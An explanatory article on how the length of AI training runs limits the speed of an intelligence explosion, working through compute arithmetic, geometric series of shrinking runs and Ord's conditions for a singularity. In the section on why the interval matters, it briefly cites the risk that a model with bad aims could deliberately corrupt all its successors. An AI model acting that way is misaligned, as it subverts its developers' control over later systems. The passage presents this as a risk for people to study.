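# How fast successive AI training runs could follow one another, and what that implies for takeoff speed

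## Training runs, generations and takeoff speed

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For the largest models, a run can occupy a data centre for months. AI companies increasingly use their existing models to help build new ones. If AI comes to do most of the research, progress could become far faster than it is under human researchers. People who study this possibility call its extreme form an intelligence explosion. How fast it could be depends partly on how long each new model must train before it can help build the next.

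Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI. The figure deserves some caution because the company was measuring its own work, but even if it is only roughly right, the length of a training run matters in practice.

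### What happens in a training run

A run from scratch begins with random weights. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model receives stretches of text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. The training program measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced it, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. It then repeats this step with another batch of text. Many chips can divide the work within a step, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

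A model fresh from pretraining can imitate its training text, which already requires fluency and some basic reasoning. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, described post-training as far shorter than pretraining, though they already saw signs that it was growing longer and contributing more to capabilities. Unless qualified, "training run" means the whole process from random weights, including pretraining.

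In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compute means the total arithmetic over the entire run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Four quantities fix it:

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Speed per chip is the manufacturer's rated peak. Chips in a real cluster fall short of that peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the run achieves. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains that the industry usually measures it as the model's actual throughput divided by the peak on the vendor's data sheet.

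A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds).

According to the formula, a developer can shorten a training run by buying more chips, buying faster ones, raising utilisation, or doing less arithmetic. Much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress through better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. That rules out the first two options. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it could shorten the example run from 100 days to no less than 40, and any larger cut has to come from doing less arithmetic.

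### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of physical compute. Better architectures, data or training methods can achieve the same result with fewer operations, and doubling efficiency halves the compute needed. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It measures a training run by how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it.

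Suppose researchers raise efficiency fourfold after the run above, and the cluster stays the same. They can use the gain in different ways:

| Use of the gain | Training time | Physical compute | Effective compute, relative to the old run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for capability | 100 days | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 times |
| Split | 50 days | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 times |
| All for speed | 25 days | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | the same |

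A developer who uses part of an efficiency gain to shorten a training run can't use that same part to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson imagine a 30-fold gain, with a factor of three used to cut a two-month run to a third of its length and the remaining factor of ten used to train a more powerful model. They also note that developers have generally been more excited by better models than by cheaper equivalents of old ones, which helps explain why runs don't automatically get shorter as methods improve.

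How fast efficiency grows is uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate from the research group Epoch that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 5 times a year from Meta's first family of LLaMA models, with an interval from 2 to 10, and one of 4 times a year from LLaMA 2, with an interval from 1 to 10. (A factor of 1 would mean no progress at all.)

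Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that the gain from algorithmic progress depends on the size of the run, so quoting any single multiplier can mislead. An earlier estimate put the improvement over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the paper suggests that at a small scale of 10^16 FLOP it could be only 20-fold. Most of the improvement at large scale came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, which helps more as runs grow. A developer who keeps using efficiency gains to shrink its runs may therefore gain less than the headline figure implies. The effect is probably slight over one fourfold step, but it might matter a good deal over a long series of shrinking runs.

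### Generations and chains

A generation is one cycle of doing research, training a model, and using that model to help build the next. A chain is a sequence of generations in which each model helps produce its successor. Generation time is the calendar time one generation takes. The research part is spent inventing and testing new methods, preparing data and writing code, and the training part is the run itself.

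Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, likewise divides the loop into training and research. It estimates that a frontier training run took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. If that gap is the length of a generation, training took between an eighth and a quarter of it, and research took the rest.

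More and faster AI researchers can speed up research directly, and a finished training run makes many of them available, because running a copy of a model takes much less compute than training it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a cluster able to train a frontier system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. These copies can look for ways to shorten the next training run, but their extra thinking can't make a run already under way finish sooner.

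Forethought's simplest analysis assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, developers keep improving their methods while a run is in progress. This overlap saves time, but a model cannot contribute to its successor until its training is finished, so each generation lasts at least as long as its training run.

The term "generation time" comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which borrows it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The paper applies it to every loop by which AI might improve AI, from seconds for a redesign of the software around a model, through months for better pretraining, to decades for a new way of making chips. It also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which is easy to confuse with it. For example, a chain that quadruples some measure of capability every twelve months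 has the same doubling time as one that doubles it every six, but the first produces one new model a year and the second produces two. A published trend in doubling times is therefore not enough to determine how often a new model joins the chain.

### Good's argument and the objection from retraining

The idea that such a chain might run away is much older than large training runs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design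 all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use.

The argument gives the order of events but not their timing. If every new machine took ten years to build, the same premises would describe slow improvement. They imply an explosion in any ordinary sense only if we also assume that improvements do not become too hard to find as the easy ones run out, and that each cycle of improvement does not take too long.

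The retraining objection is to the claim about time. A new neural network design, however brilliant, has to be trained before it works, and at the frontier that takes months. On Forethought's 2025 figures, if AI reduced the research part of a generation to nothing and training runs still took three months, each generation would take three months instead of twelve to twenty-four. Generations would come four to eight times faster than before, but their pace would then stop accelerating. Ten of them would take two and a half years.

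How much training time slows a takeoff depends on how much each generation can improve on the last. Eth and Davidson state the objection that training time drastically dampens progress if each generation can create systems "only so much more intelligent than themselves". If a single run could take AI from human-level research to something far beyond it, the delay would be one run. The objection is stronger if that improvement takes many runs.

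Eth and Davidson reply that developers might get a long way with improvements that need no long run, such as brief fine-tuning or better software around a finished model. Developers might also spend efficiency gains on making each run shorter than the last, as in the table above. Whether an endless series of such runs would fit into a finite time depends on how quickly they shrink. Eth and Davidson add that developers now set run lengths by weighing the price of computing against the value of finishing early, and would have a much stronger reason to finish early if models went out of date in weeks. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one, but concede that the question is open. Forethought reaches a similar view, provided that developers can spread the training work over enough chips at once. If they can't, it says, retraining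 could slow progress much more.

### Why the interval matters

Developers can use the time between one model and the next to test what they have built and decide whether to continue, and governments can use it to learn what current systems do in the world. Each generation allows at least three months for this if training runs take three months, but could allow as little as three days if runs take three days, unless someone chooses to wait.

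*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several risks of successive training runs coming faster. AI capabilities would advance more quickly relative to safety research and deliberation inside the company. Larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems, and one model with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. These risks don't require an explosion in any strict sense, because a uniform tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. The paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially those for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

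Fast software progress also creates a problem for regulation. Many proposals choose which models to scrutinize by the physical compute used to train them. If efficiency rises quickly, a run below the legal threshold can produce a more capable model than last year's run above it, and Eth and Davidson warn that such rules would soon go out of date. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an article for the news site Axios, that some of AI's leading figures think the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

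### What "takeoff speed" measures

Takeoff speed is roughly how much calendar time passes between AI that can do AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Authors choose different start and end points, so readers need to know which points each estimate uses before comparing them.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* shows how much the forecast speed of takeoff can depend on how takeoff is measured. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100, it gives roughly a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100% in under a year, and a 50% chance that this will take under three years. If takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of AI research and development, the same forecast gives chances of about 10% and 30%. The economic measure gives a faster takeoff because the forecast expects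 AI research to be automated earlier than the economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development when it reaches 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

Other choices of start and end point differ more. Forethought's simulations begin when AI fully automates AI research and end when simulated capability goes to infinity, which would not happen in a real system. GovAI describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which is a rate with no end point.

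The labels "slow" and "fast" can also mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes people who believe in a gradual takeoff from those who expect lasting bottlenecks. It cites the researcher Paul Christiano for the gradual view, and he expects a dramatic but continuous acceleration. On the rapid view, much of the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before it had significant economic effects. In that case, measuring takeoff from when those effects appear would miss its beginning.

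Evidence on how fast takeoff could be includes mathematics, simulations, the record of real training runs, and the engineering limits on shortening them. It also includes experiments on improving finished models, studies of what AI research needs besides clever researchers, and forecasts.

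## When each run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last

Suppose the first training run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before. The second run takes 50 days, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5. The runs after the first add up to less than 100 days, however many there are, because each takes only half of what remains of those 100 days.

More generally, let T be the length of the first run, and let q be the ratio of each run's length to the length of the run before. The later runs take Tq, Tq^2, Tq^3 and so on. Call their total S. Multiplying every term by q gives the same list with its first term missing, so qS = S − Tq. Rearranging gives

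S = Tq / (1 − q)

This holds only if q is below 1. If the chain stops after n later runs, they take Tq(1 − q^n) / (1 − q). For a first run of 100 days:

| q | First ten later runs | Length of the tenth | All later runs, without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9 days | 2.3 hours | 100 days |
| 0.8 | 357 days | 11 days | 400 days |
| 0.9 | 586 days | 35 days | 900 days |
| 1 | 1,000 days | 100 days | no limit |
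| 1.1 | 1,753 days | 259 days | no limit |

At q = 1, every run takes 100 days, so the total time grows steadily. If q is above 1, each run takes longer than the last.

The limit on total time is very sensitive to q when q is close to 1. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the limit from 900 days to 1,900, and at 0.99 it is 9,900 days, or 27 years. These cases would be hard to distinguish using the lengths of a few real runs. But the limit matters less if a takeoff needs only a few runs. Ten later runs at q = 0.9 take 586 days, compared with 1,000 if run length stayed constant. That saving is useful but would hardly change the nature of the takeoff.

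Eth and Davidson calculate this sum for a first run of two months. Including that run, the total is 20 months for q = 0.9 and 8 months for q = 0.75.

On a fixed cluster at constant utilisation, physical compute is proportional to training time, so it follows the same series. If the first run uses 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and q is 0.5, all the later runs together use at most another 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An endless chain of runs would then need only twice the compute of the first, excluding compute used for experiments.

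### What sets the ratio

Effective compute grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, cluster speed and run length. Suppose that from one generation to the next, efficiency rises g-fold, the cluster becomes k times as fast, and the developer wants h times as much effective compute. The length of the run changes by the factor q, so h = g × k × q, and

q = h / (gk)

If efficiency rises fourfold, the developer wants twice the effective compute, and the cluster stays the same, then q = 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5. Every generation then splits its fourfold gain evenly between more effective compute and a shorter run, as in the earlier table. In Eth and Davidson's 30-fold example, h is 10 and q is one third. If every generation could repeat that and the first run took two months, all later runs combined would take one month.

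The formula also allows runs to shorten because the cluster grows, but this can't go on for long. Suppose that from one run to the next, efficiency doubles, the cluster triples and the developer wants three times the effective compute. Then q is again 0.5, but each run uses 1.5 times as much physical compute as the last, so total compute has no limit even though total time does. The developer would have to triple the cluster for every run, even when runs are only hours apart. A long chain can fit into a short time without an impossible supply of chips only if h is smaller than g, meaning that efficiency improves faster than the developer increases effective compute.

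Treating g as a constant is probably the weakest part of this calculation, because g may fall from one generation to the next as improvements become harder to find. With h held at 2 and a fixed cluster, q rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when g drops from 4 to 3, and to 1 when g drops to 2. A developer could respond by accepting a smaller h, but the next generation of AI researchers would then be less capable than with a larger h, and would presumably find fewer improvements. Eth and Davidson concede that keeping software progress accelerating might leave nothing to spare for shortening runs.

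### How long the efficiency gains last

No one expects efficiency to rise forever, and estimates of how much further it could rise vary widely. If the remaining gain were ten orders of magnitude, a round number used for illustration, a fourfold gain per generation would exhaust it in about 17 generations, since 4^17 is roughly 1.7 × 10^10. If half of each gain (a factor of two) goes into shorter runs, then over those generations effective compute per run rises by only about five orders of magnitude, while run length falls by about the same factor.

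The developer's choice of h determines how quickly the chain finishes and how much it achieves. With a 100-day first run, g = 4, a fixed cluster and no time for research, the possibilities look like this:

| Effective compute, growth per generation (h) | q | Time for 17 later runs | Total growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 33 days | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 days | about 10^5 |
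| 3 | 0.75 | 298 days | about 10^8 |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 750 days | about 10^9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,700 days | about 10^10 |

The first five orders of magnitude take 100 days, the next three take another 200, and the last two take nearly four years. A developer in a hurry would therefore have good reason to give up some capability for speed, though probably not half of every gain.

The fast rows also contain some implausible runs. At q = 0.5, the seventeenth run after the first would last about a minute and use less than a hundred-thousandth of the first run's physical compute. Efficiency gains seem to be smaller for smaller runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, so a chain whose runs shrink this much might never achieve all ten orders of magnitude.

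### A shortest possible run

Suppose no run can take less than ten days, for instance because its steps have to follow one another and each takes some time. With q = 0.5, the first three later runs take 50, 25 and 12.5 days. The next would have taken 6.25 days but takes ten, as do all the runs after it. Ten later runs take 157.5 days in total, instead of just under 100. A hundred take 1,057.5 days, and the total grows without limit as runs are added.

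The floor on run length slows takeoff less than it might seem to, because once runs can't get any shorter, the developer can put all of each efficiency gain into capability. After ten generations at g = 4, efficiency has risen about a million-fold with or without the floor. Without the floor, the latest run is about a thousand times shorter than the first, so effective compute has risen about a thousandfold. With the floor, the run is only ten times shorter, so effective compute has risen about 100,000-fold. The chain without a floor takes all 17 generations and about 100 days to get that far. In this example, the floor delays a 100,000-fold gain by about two months, provided researchers can still find a fourfold improvement every ten days.

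Once generations stop getting shorter, the growth of capability depends on how much each one adds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that with a fixed generation time, capability grows linearly if each generation adds the same amount, and exponentially if each adds the same proportion. The paper finds the exponential case quite plausible. In that case, AI progress would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as generations shortened, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then flatten out as capability approached some ceiling. A model in which generations keep getting shorter could describe the accelerating phase well but fail later. For example, if the first run took 100 days and each later run were 10% shorter than the one before, it would take 22 later runs, lasting about 810 days in total, to bring the length of a run down to ten days.

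### Research that doesn't get faster

So far research has taken no time. If each generation also needs 30 days of research before training can start, and those 30 days never shrink, then n further generations take

30n + 100(1 − 0.5^n) days

for q = 0.5. Ten generations take about 400 days, of which 300 are research. The training term stops growing at 100 days but the research term never does, so the total has no limit. Shortening the runs faster helps very little by then. Even if training took no time at all, ten generations would need 300 days.

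By Forethought's figures, research takes about nine months of a one-year generation. If it stayed that slow, ten generations would take at least seven and a half years. An endless series of generations can fit into a finite time only if research time also shrinks, and fast enough that its total stays finite. If the first further generation needs 30 days of research and each later one needs half as much as the one before, research adds no more than 60 days.

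AI researchers could well shorten this stage, but adding more of them can't make up for a delay that stays the same. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI research as a loop in which an improvement in capability raises the productivity of later research only after a delay. The delay covers the research, training, testing and deployment needed to turn the improvement into greater research ability in a successor system. A "reproduction number" R compares the strength of this feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement grows each time it goes round the loop.

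More research effort makes that growth faster, but only up to a rate of ln(R) divided by the delay. With R = 2 and a delay of 40 days, an extra improvement can double in size at most once every 40 days, however much research is done in between. Only a shorter delay or a higher R raises the limit. Burtsev's result applies to small departures from an existing path of progress, so it isn't a forecast of capability itself. R can also fall below 1 as improvements become harder to find, which would end the self-amplification even if the delay were short.

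### Overlapping research with training

Suppose research and training each take 30 days. If the developer does one after the other, a new model appears every 60 days. If the researchers design the next model while the current one trains, a new model appears every 30 days.

Overlapping design and training in this way doesn't make the feedback loop twice as fast. Suppose model 5 trains from day 0 to day 30 while researchers use model 4 to design model 6, which then trains from day 30 to day 60. Model 5 only becomes available on day 30, so the first model it can help design from the start is model 7, which finishes training on day 90. That is 60 days after model 5 finished, the same as without any overlap. The developer now has two parallel chains, one of odd-numbered models and one of even-numbered models. Discoveries from each chain can be used in the other, which may well speed both up, but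 an improvement in a model's research ability still takes 60 days to produce a better model.

A developer could save a copy of model 5 halfway through its run and put it to work, but this amounts to using the product of a shorter run. It's worth doing if the half-trained model is already better than model 4, and in that case the developer might have done better to plan shorter runs.

Overlapping two training runs on a fixed cluster gains even less. If each run gets half the chips, it takes twice as long, so the developer finishes no more runs per year and waits longer for each. In Burtsev's terms, overlap raises the throughput of research without shortening the delay. Overlap helps most when research is the slow stage, because it keeps research continuous.

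### Older versions of the argument

The idea of a chain with ever-shorter steps was originally about the speed of computers. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two "subjective years" of work, as experienced by the researchers. When human-level AI systems take over the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. This is the geometric series with T = 2 years and q = 0.5, and it reaches its limit after four years.

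Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and separates it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent. The two could happen together. If each machine were twice as fast as its predecessor and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within the four years. Chalmers says physics rules this out, but he thinks both might still go far beyond human levels before reaching physical limits. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky's article was labelled "obsolete", and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

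Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inference, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits him with the sequence of two years, one year and half a year as well. That sequence isn't in the original essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected the cost of computing to halve every four years, and then every two once the community of AI computer scientists was as large as the human one. He described what would follow with two equations:

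dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including AI, and x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on AI (unrelated to Burtsev's R). An R of 1 would buy, in one year at constant prices, as much AI research capacity as the whole human community had. A sets the pace at which a community of the original size improves computers. Cheaper computing lets the same money add more AI scientists, and more scientists bring the price of computing down faster. Solomonoff calculated that c goes to infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01.

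He took the middle case as his example, with $10 million a year to spend at a time when machines equal to the human community cost $100 million. He didn't believe in the infinity and expected the equations to break down first, most likely because costs would stop falling exponentially. He still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. Solomonoff also noticed that training an intelligent machine would be expensive but copying its memory into the next machine would be cheap, so he treated training as a cost that developers could largely avoid after the first machine. His equations include no delay for training each new generation.

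Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, related computer speed V to the world's stock of knowledge W. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = exp(W). If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, which goes to infinity as t rises to zero. On this curve, speed doubles between t = −4 and t = −2, again by t = −1, and again by t = −0.5. These doublings take 2, 1 and 0.5 units of time, so they form the same halving chain.

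Moravec thought this first assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore tried weaker ones. With V = W the growth was only exponential, but with V = W^2 the singularity returned, to his surprise. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced that analysis with a cleaner one. If x grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n), starting from 1, the solution is

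x(t) = (n / (n − t))^n

which goes to infinity at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore gives a singularity, although one that recedes as the exponent approaches 1. In terms of the geometric series, each doubling of x takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. An exponent of 2 means n = 1 and a ratio of 0.5. An exponent of 1.1 means n = 10 and a ratio of about 0.93, and at an exponent of exactly 1 the ratio is 1 and the growth is exponential. Moravec also found growth in between, where doubling times keep shrinking but not by a fixed fraction, and x rises as a double exponential without a singularity.

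These ratios describe doubling times, not generation times. In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, a gain in speed helps research immediately. A new AI model can't help until its training ends, so we can infer little about a chain of training runs from a singularity in their equations unless the runs keep getting shorter.

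## What it takes for infinitely many generations to fit in finite time

If each training run takes half as long as the last, infinitely many runs can fit in a finite time. The same is true of other chains of runs, including some whose generations shrink much more slowly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, works out exactly which ones. It also criticises a common way of modelling takeoff, in which capability rises smoothly and generations aren't represented.

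### The continuous model

The usual model has one equation:

dA/dt = kA^m

Here A is capability, k sets the overall pace, and m determines how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. Capability grows linearly when m = 0 and exponentially when m = 1. When m is above 1, capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, called a finite-time singularity.

As in Moravec's equations, each doubling of A then takes a fixed fraction, 2^(1−m), of the time of the one before. Starting from A0, the time to infinity is

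1 / (k(m − 1)A0^(m−1))

The equation comes from economic models of research, in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ, and doubling software efficiency, A, makes the next proportional gain 2^β times harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles the number of researchers, and m is 1 + λ − β. So m is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. This is the same condition as r being above 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

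Ord notes that A measures efficiency in this version, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour without any researcher becoming more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He is unsure whether anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. A model with a singularity can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise before it breaks down.

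### Faster than exponential but never infinite

If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential has a singularity. Moravec found that other functions allow growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. For any rule dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. There is a singularity only if that integral is finite.

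Ord's example of growth in between is

dA/dt = A log A

If capability A grows at a rate of A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential. But it never reaches infinity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, although extremely slowly. The solution is a double exponential, A0^(e^t). Starting from 2, capability is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four.

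Growth like this could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn from one another. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the word "singularity", proposed the same equation for the same reason in 2003. Ord concedes that it's a narrow case among continuous models. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity, and if ideas got harder to find, growth could easily be no faster than exponential.

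A rising growth rate is not enough to identify a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t^2), where t is time in months, and would be finite at every date.

### Counting generations

In a chain of AI models, capability rises in steps. If generation n ends with capability A_n, then

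A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

However fast f grows, A_n is finite for every n, because it is the sum of a finite start and finitely many finite gains. Only infinitely many generations could take capability past every level. Ord therefore adds the time that each generation takes and proves that capability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
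- Capability grows without bound as generations accumulate. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without bound over the generations, all the generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before then. Both conditions are necessary. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and together they add a finite amount of capability. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations can't exceed it.

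Generation times can approach zero and still fail the Zeno condition. Suppose the nth generation takes 100/n days, so the first four take 100, 50, 33 and 25 days. A thousand generations take 749 days, a million take 1,439, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation instead takes 100/n^1.01 days, the series meets the condition. The tenth generation is only about five hours shorter, at 9.8 days instead of 10, but all the infinitely many generations now fit into 10,058 days, or about 27 and a half years.

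A large gain in each generation can't make up for failing the Zeno condition. Ord imagines a chain with generation times of 1/n that has no singularity, even though every generation multiplies capability by 2^A. A chain with generation times of 1/n^1.01 does have one, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

These two chains also show how little a singularity can matter in practice. Suppose that in both, the first generation takes 100 days and capability starts at 1. In the chain without a singularity, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048 in the first six months, and the fourth generation, less than a month later, raises it to a number with 620 digits. The chain with a singularity takes nearly four years and a million generations to reach about 15, and 17 years to reach 100. Over the next few years, the chain without a singularity would be far more worrying.

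### What a floor on generation time leaves possible

If no generation can be shorter than some minimum, the Zeno condition fails and there is no singularity. Growth can still be very fast. If capability starts at 1 and each 90-day generation adds the square of current capability, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. The corresponding continuous equation, with m = 2 and the same initial rate of progress, has the solution 1/(1 − t), where t is in units of 90 days, so it becomes infinite at day 90.

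| Capability reached | Continuous model | 90-day generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | day 45 | day 90 |
| 6 | day 75 | day 180 |
| 42 | day 88 | day 270 |
| 1,806 | just before day 90 | day 360 |
| infinity | day 90 | never |

After one generation time, the chain has only doubled, while the continuous model has reached infinity. But the chain still grows 1,806-fold within a year, and the fifth generation would take it past three million. The floor delays the 1,806-fold rise by about nine months.

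The squaring rule is only an illustration, and a generous one. If capability doubled in each generation instead, it would grow 16-fold over the same 360 days. Both chains have the same floor and neither has a singularity, so we can't use the theorem to judge which is more realistic. That depends on how much better each model is at AI research than the last, and on whether improvements get harder to find.

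The squaring chain also shows why generation time and doubling time need separate measurements. Ord defines the doubling time over a generation as

generation time / log2(new capability / old capability)

Over the first five generations, the doubling time is 90, 57, 32, 17 and 8 days, so it falls towards zero even though every generation takes 90 days. Doubling times that shrink towards zero mean that growth is faster than exponential, but only the generation times determine whether it can become infinite in finite time. Someone who plotted only the doubling times might therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a singularity was approaching.

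### When continuous models are good enough

Defenders of the continuous model can reply that every process has steps if we look closely enough, and that smooth equations often describe them well. Ord agrees when the steps are short. If a microphone picks up its own output from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes this adequately, but generations of AI may last months.

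We can test the defence by keeping the squaring rule and the initial rate of progress but shortening the generations, so that each one adds proportionally less. With 90-day generations, capability reaches 1,806 on day 360. With nine-day generations it passes that level on day 135, and with one-day generations on day 96. The continuous model gives day 90, so it is a poor approximation for 90-day generations and a good one for one-day generations. Even with one-day generations, the approximation fails close to the singularity. On day 90, when the continuous model reaches infinity, capability with one-day generations is only 28.

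Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a paper that cites Ord's, prove a general version of this. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises. As the improvements become smaller and more frequent, the time to reach any given level approaches the continuous prediction. They illustrate the effect with m = 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, for which the continuous model reaches infinity after 16.7 months:

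| Effect of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Range containing 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| doubles capability | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 |

All these chains move in steps, and all of them have a singularity. Li and colleagues show that their stepwise model has one exactly when m is above 1, the same condition as in the continuous model. This is consistent with Ord's theorem, because the waiting times in their model shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, but it weakens his remark that growth without a singularity is "the default" once we count generations. Steps prevent a singularity only if they involve a delay that greater capability can't shorten enough, and whether AI training has such a delay is an engineering question.

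In a separate model, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between making an improvement and being able to use it in research. Any such delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r, but growth is still faster than exponential if r is above 1. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability would rise from 100 times its starting level to 10,000 times in about six months, and to 100 million times in about another six.

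The proof assumes that all AI labour is subject to the delay. It doesn't cover cases where some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, help research immediately. This is probably the most important gap in the result, because AI developers make both immediate and delayed improvements.

As a rough rule, the continuous model is reliable only while its doubling time is much longer than a generation. In the illustration above, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so the third takes 2.6 months. That is shorter than Forethought's estimate of three months for a frontier training run. Unless runs become much shorter or much of the improvement needs no new run, the continuous model would exaggerate the speed of takeoff almost from the start.

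### How the choice of measure matters

All these equations treat capability as a number, but AI capability has no agreed scale, and how fast it appears to grow depends on the scale chosen. In chess, for example, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means roughly exponentially in strength. Growth in AI capability might likewise be faster than exponential on one reasonable scale and slower on another.

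Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. Ord therefore thinks researchers can look for a singularity without first deciding whether to use a measure or its logarithm.

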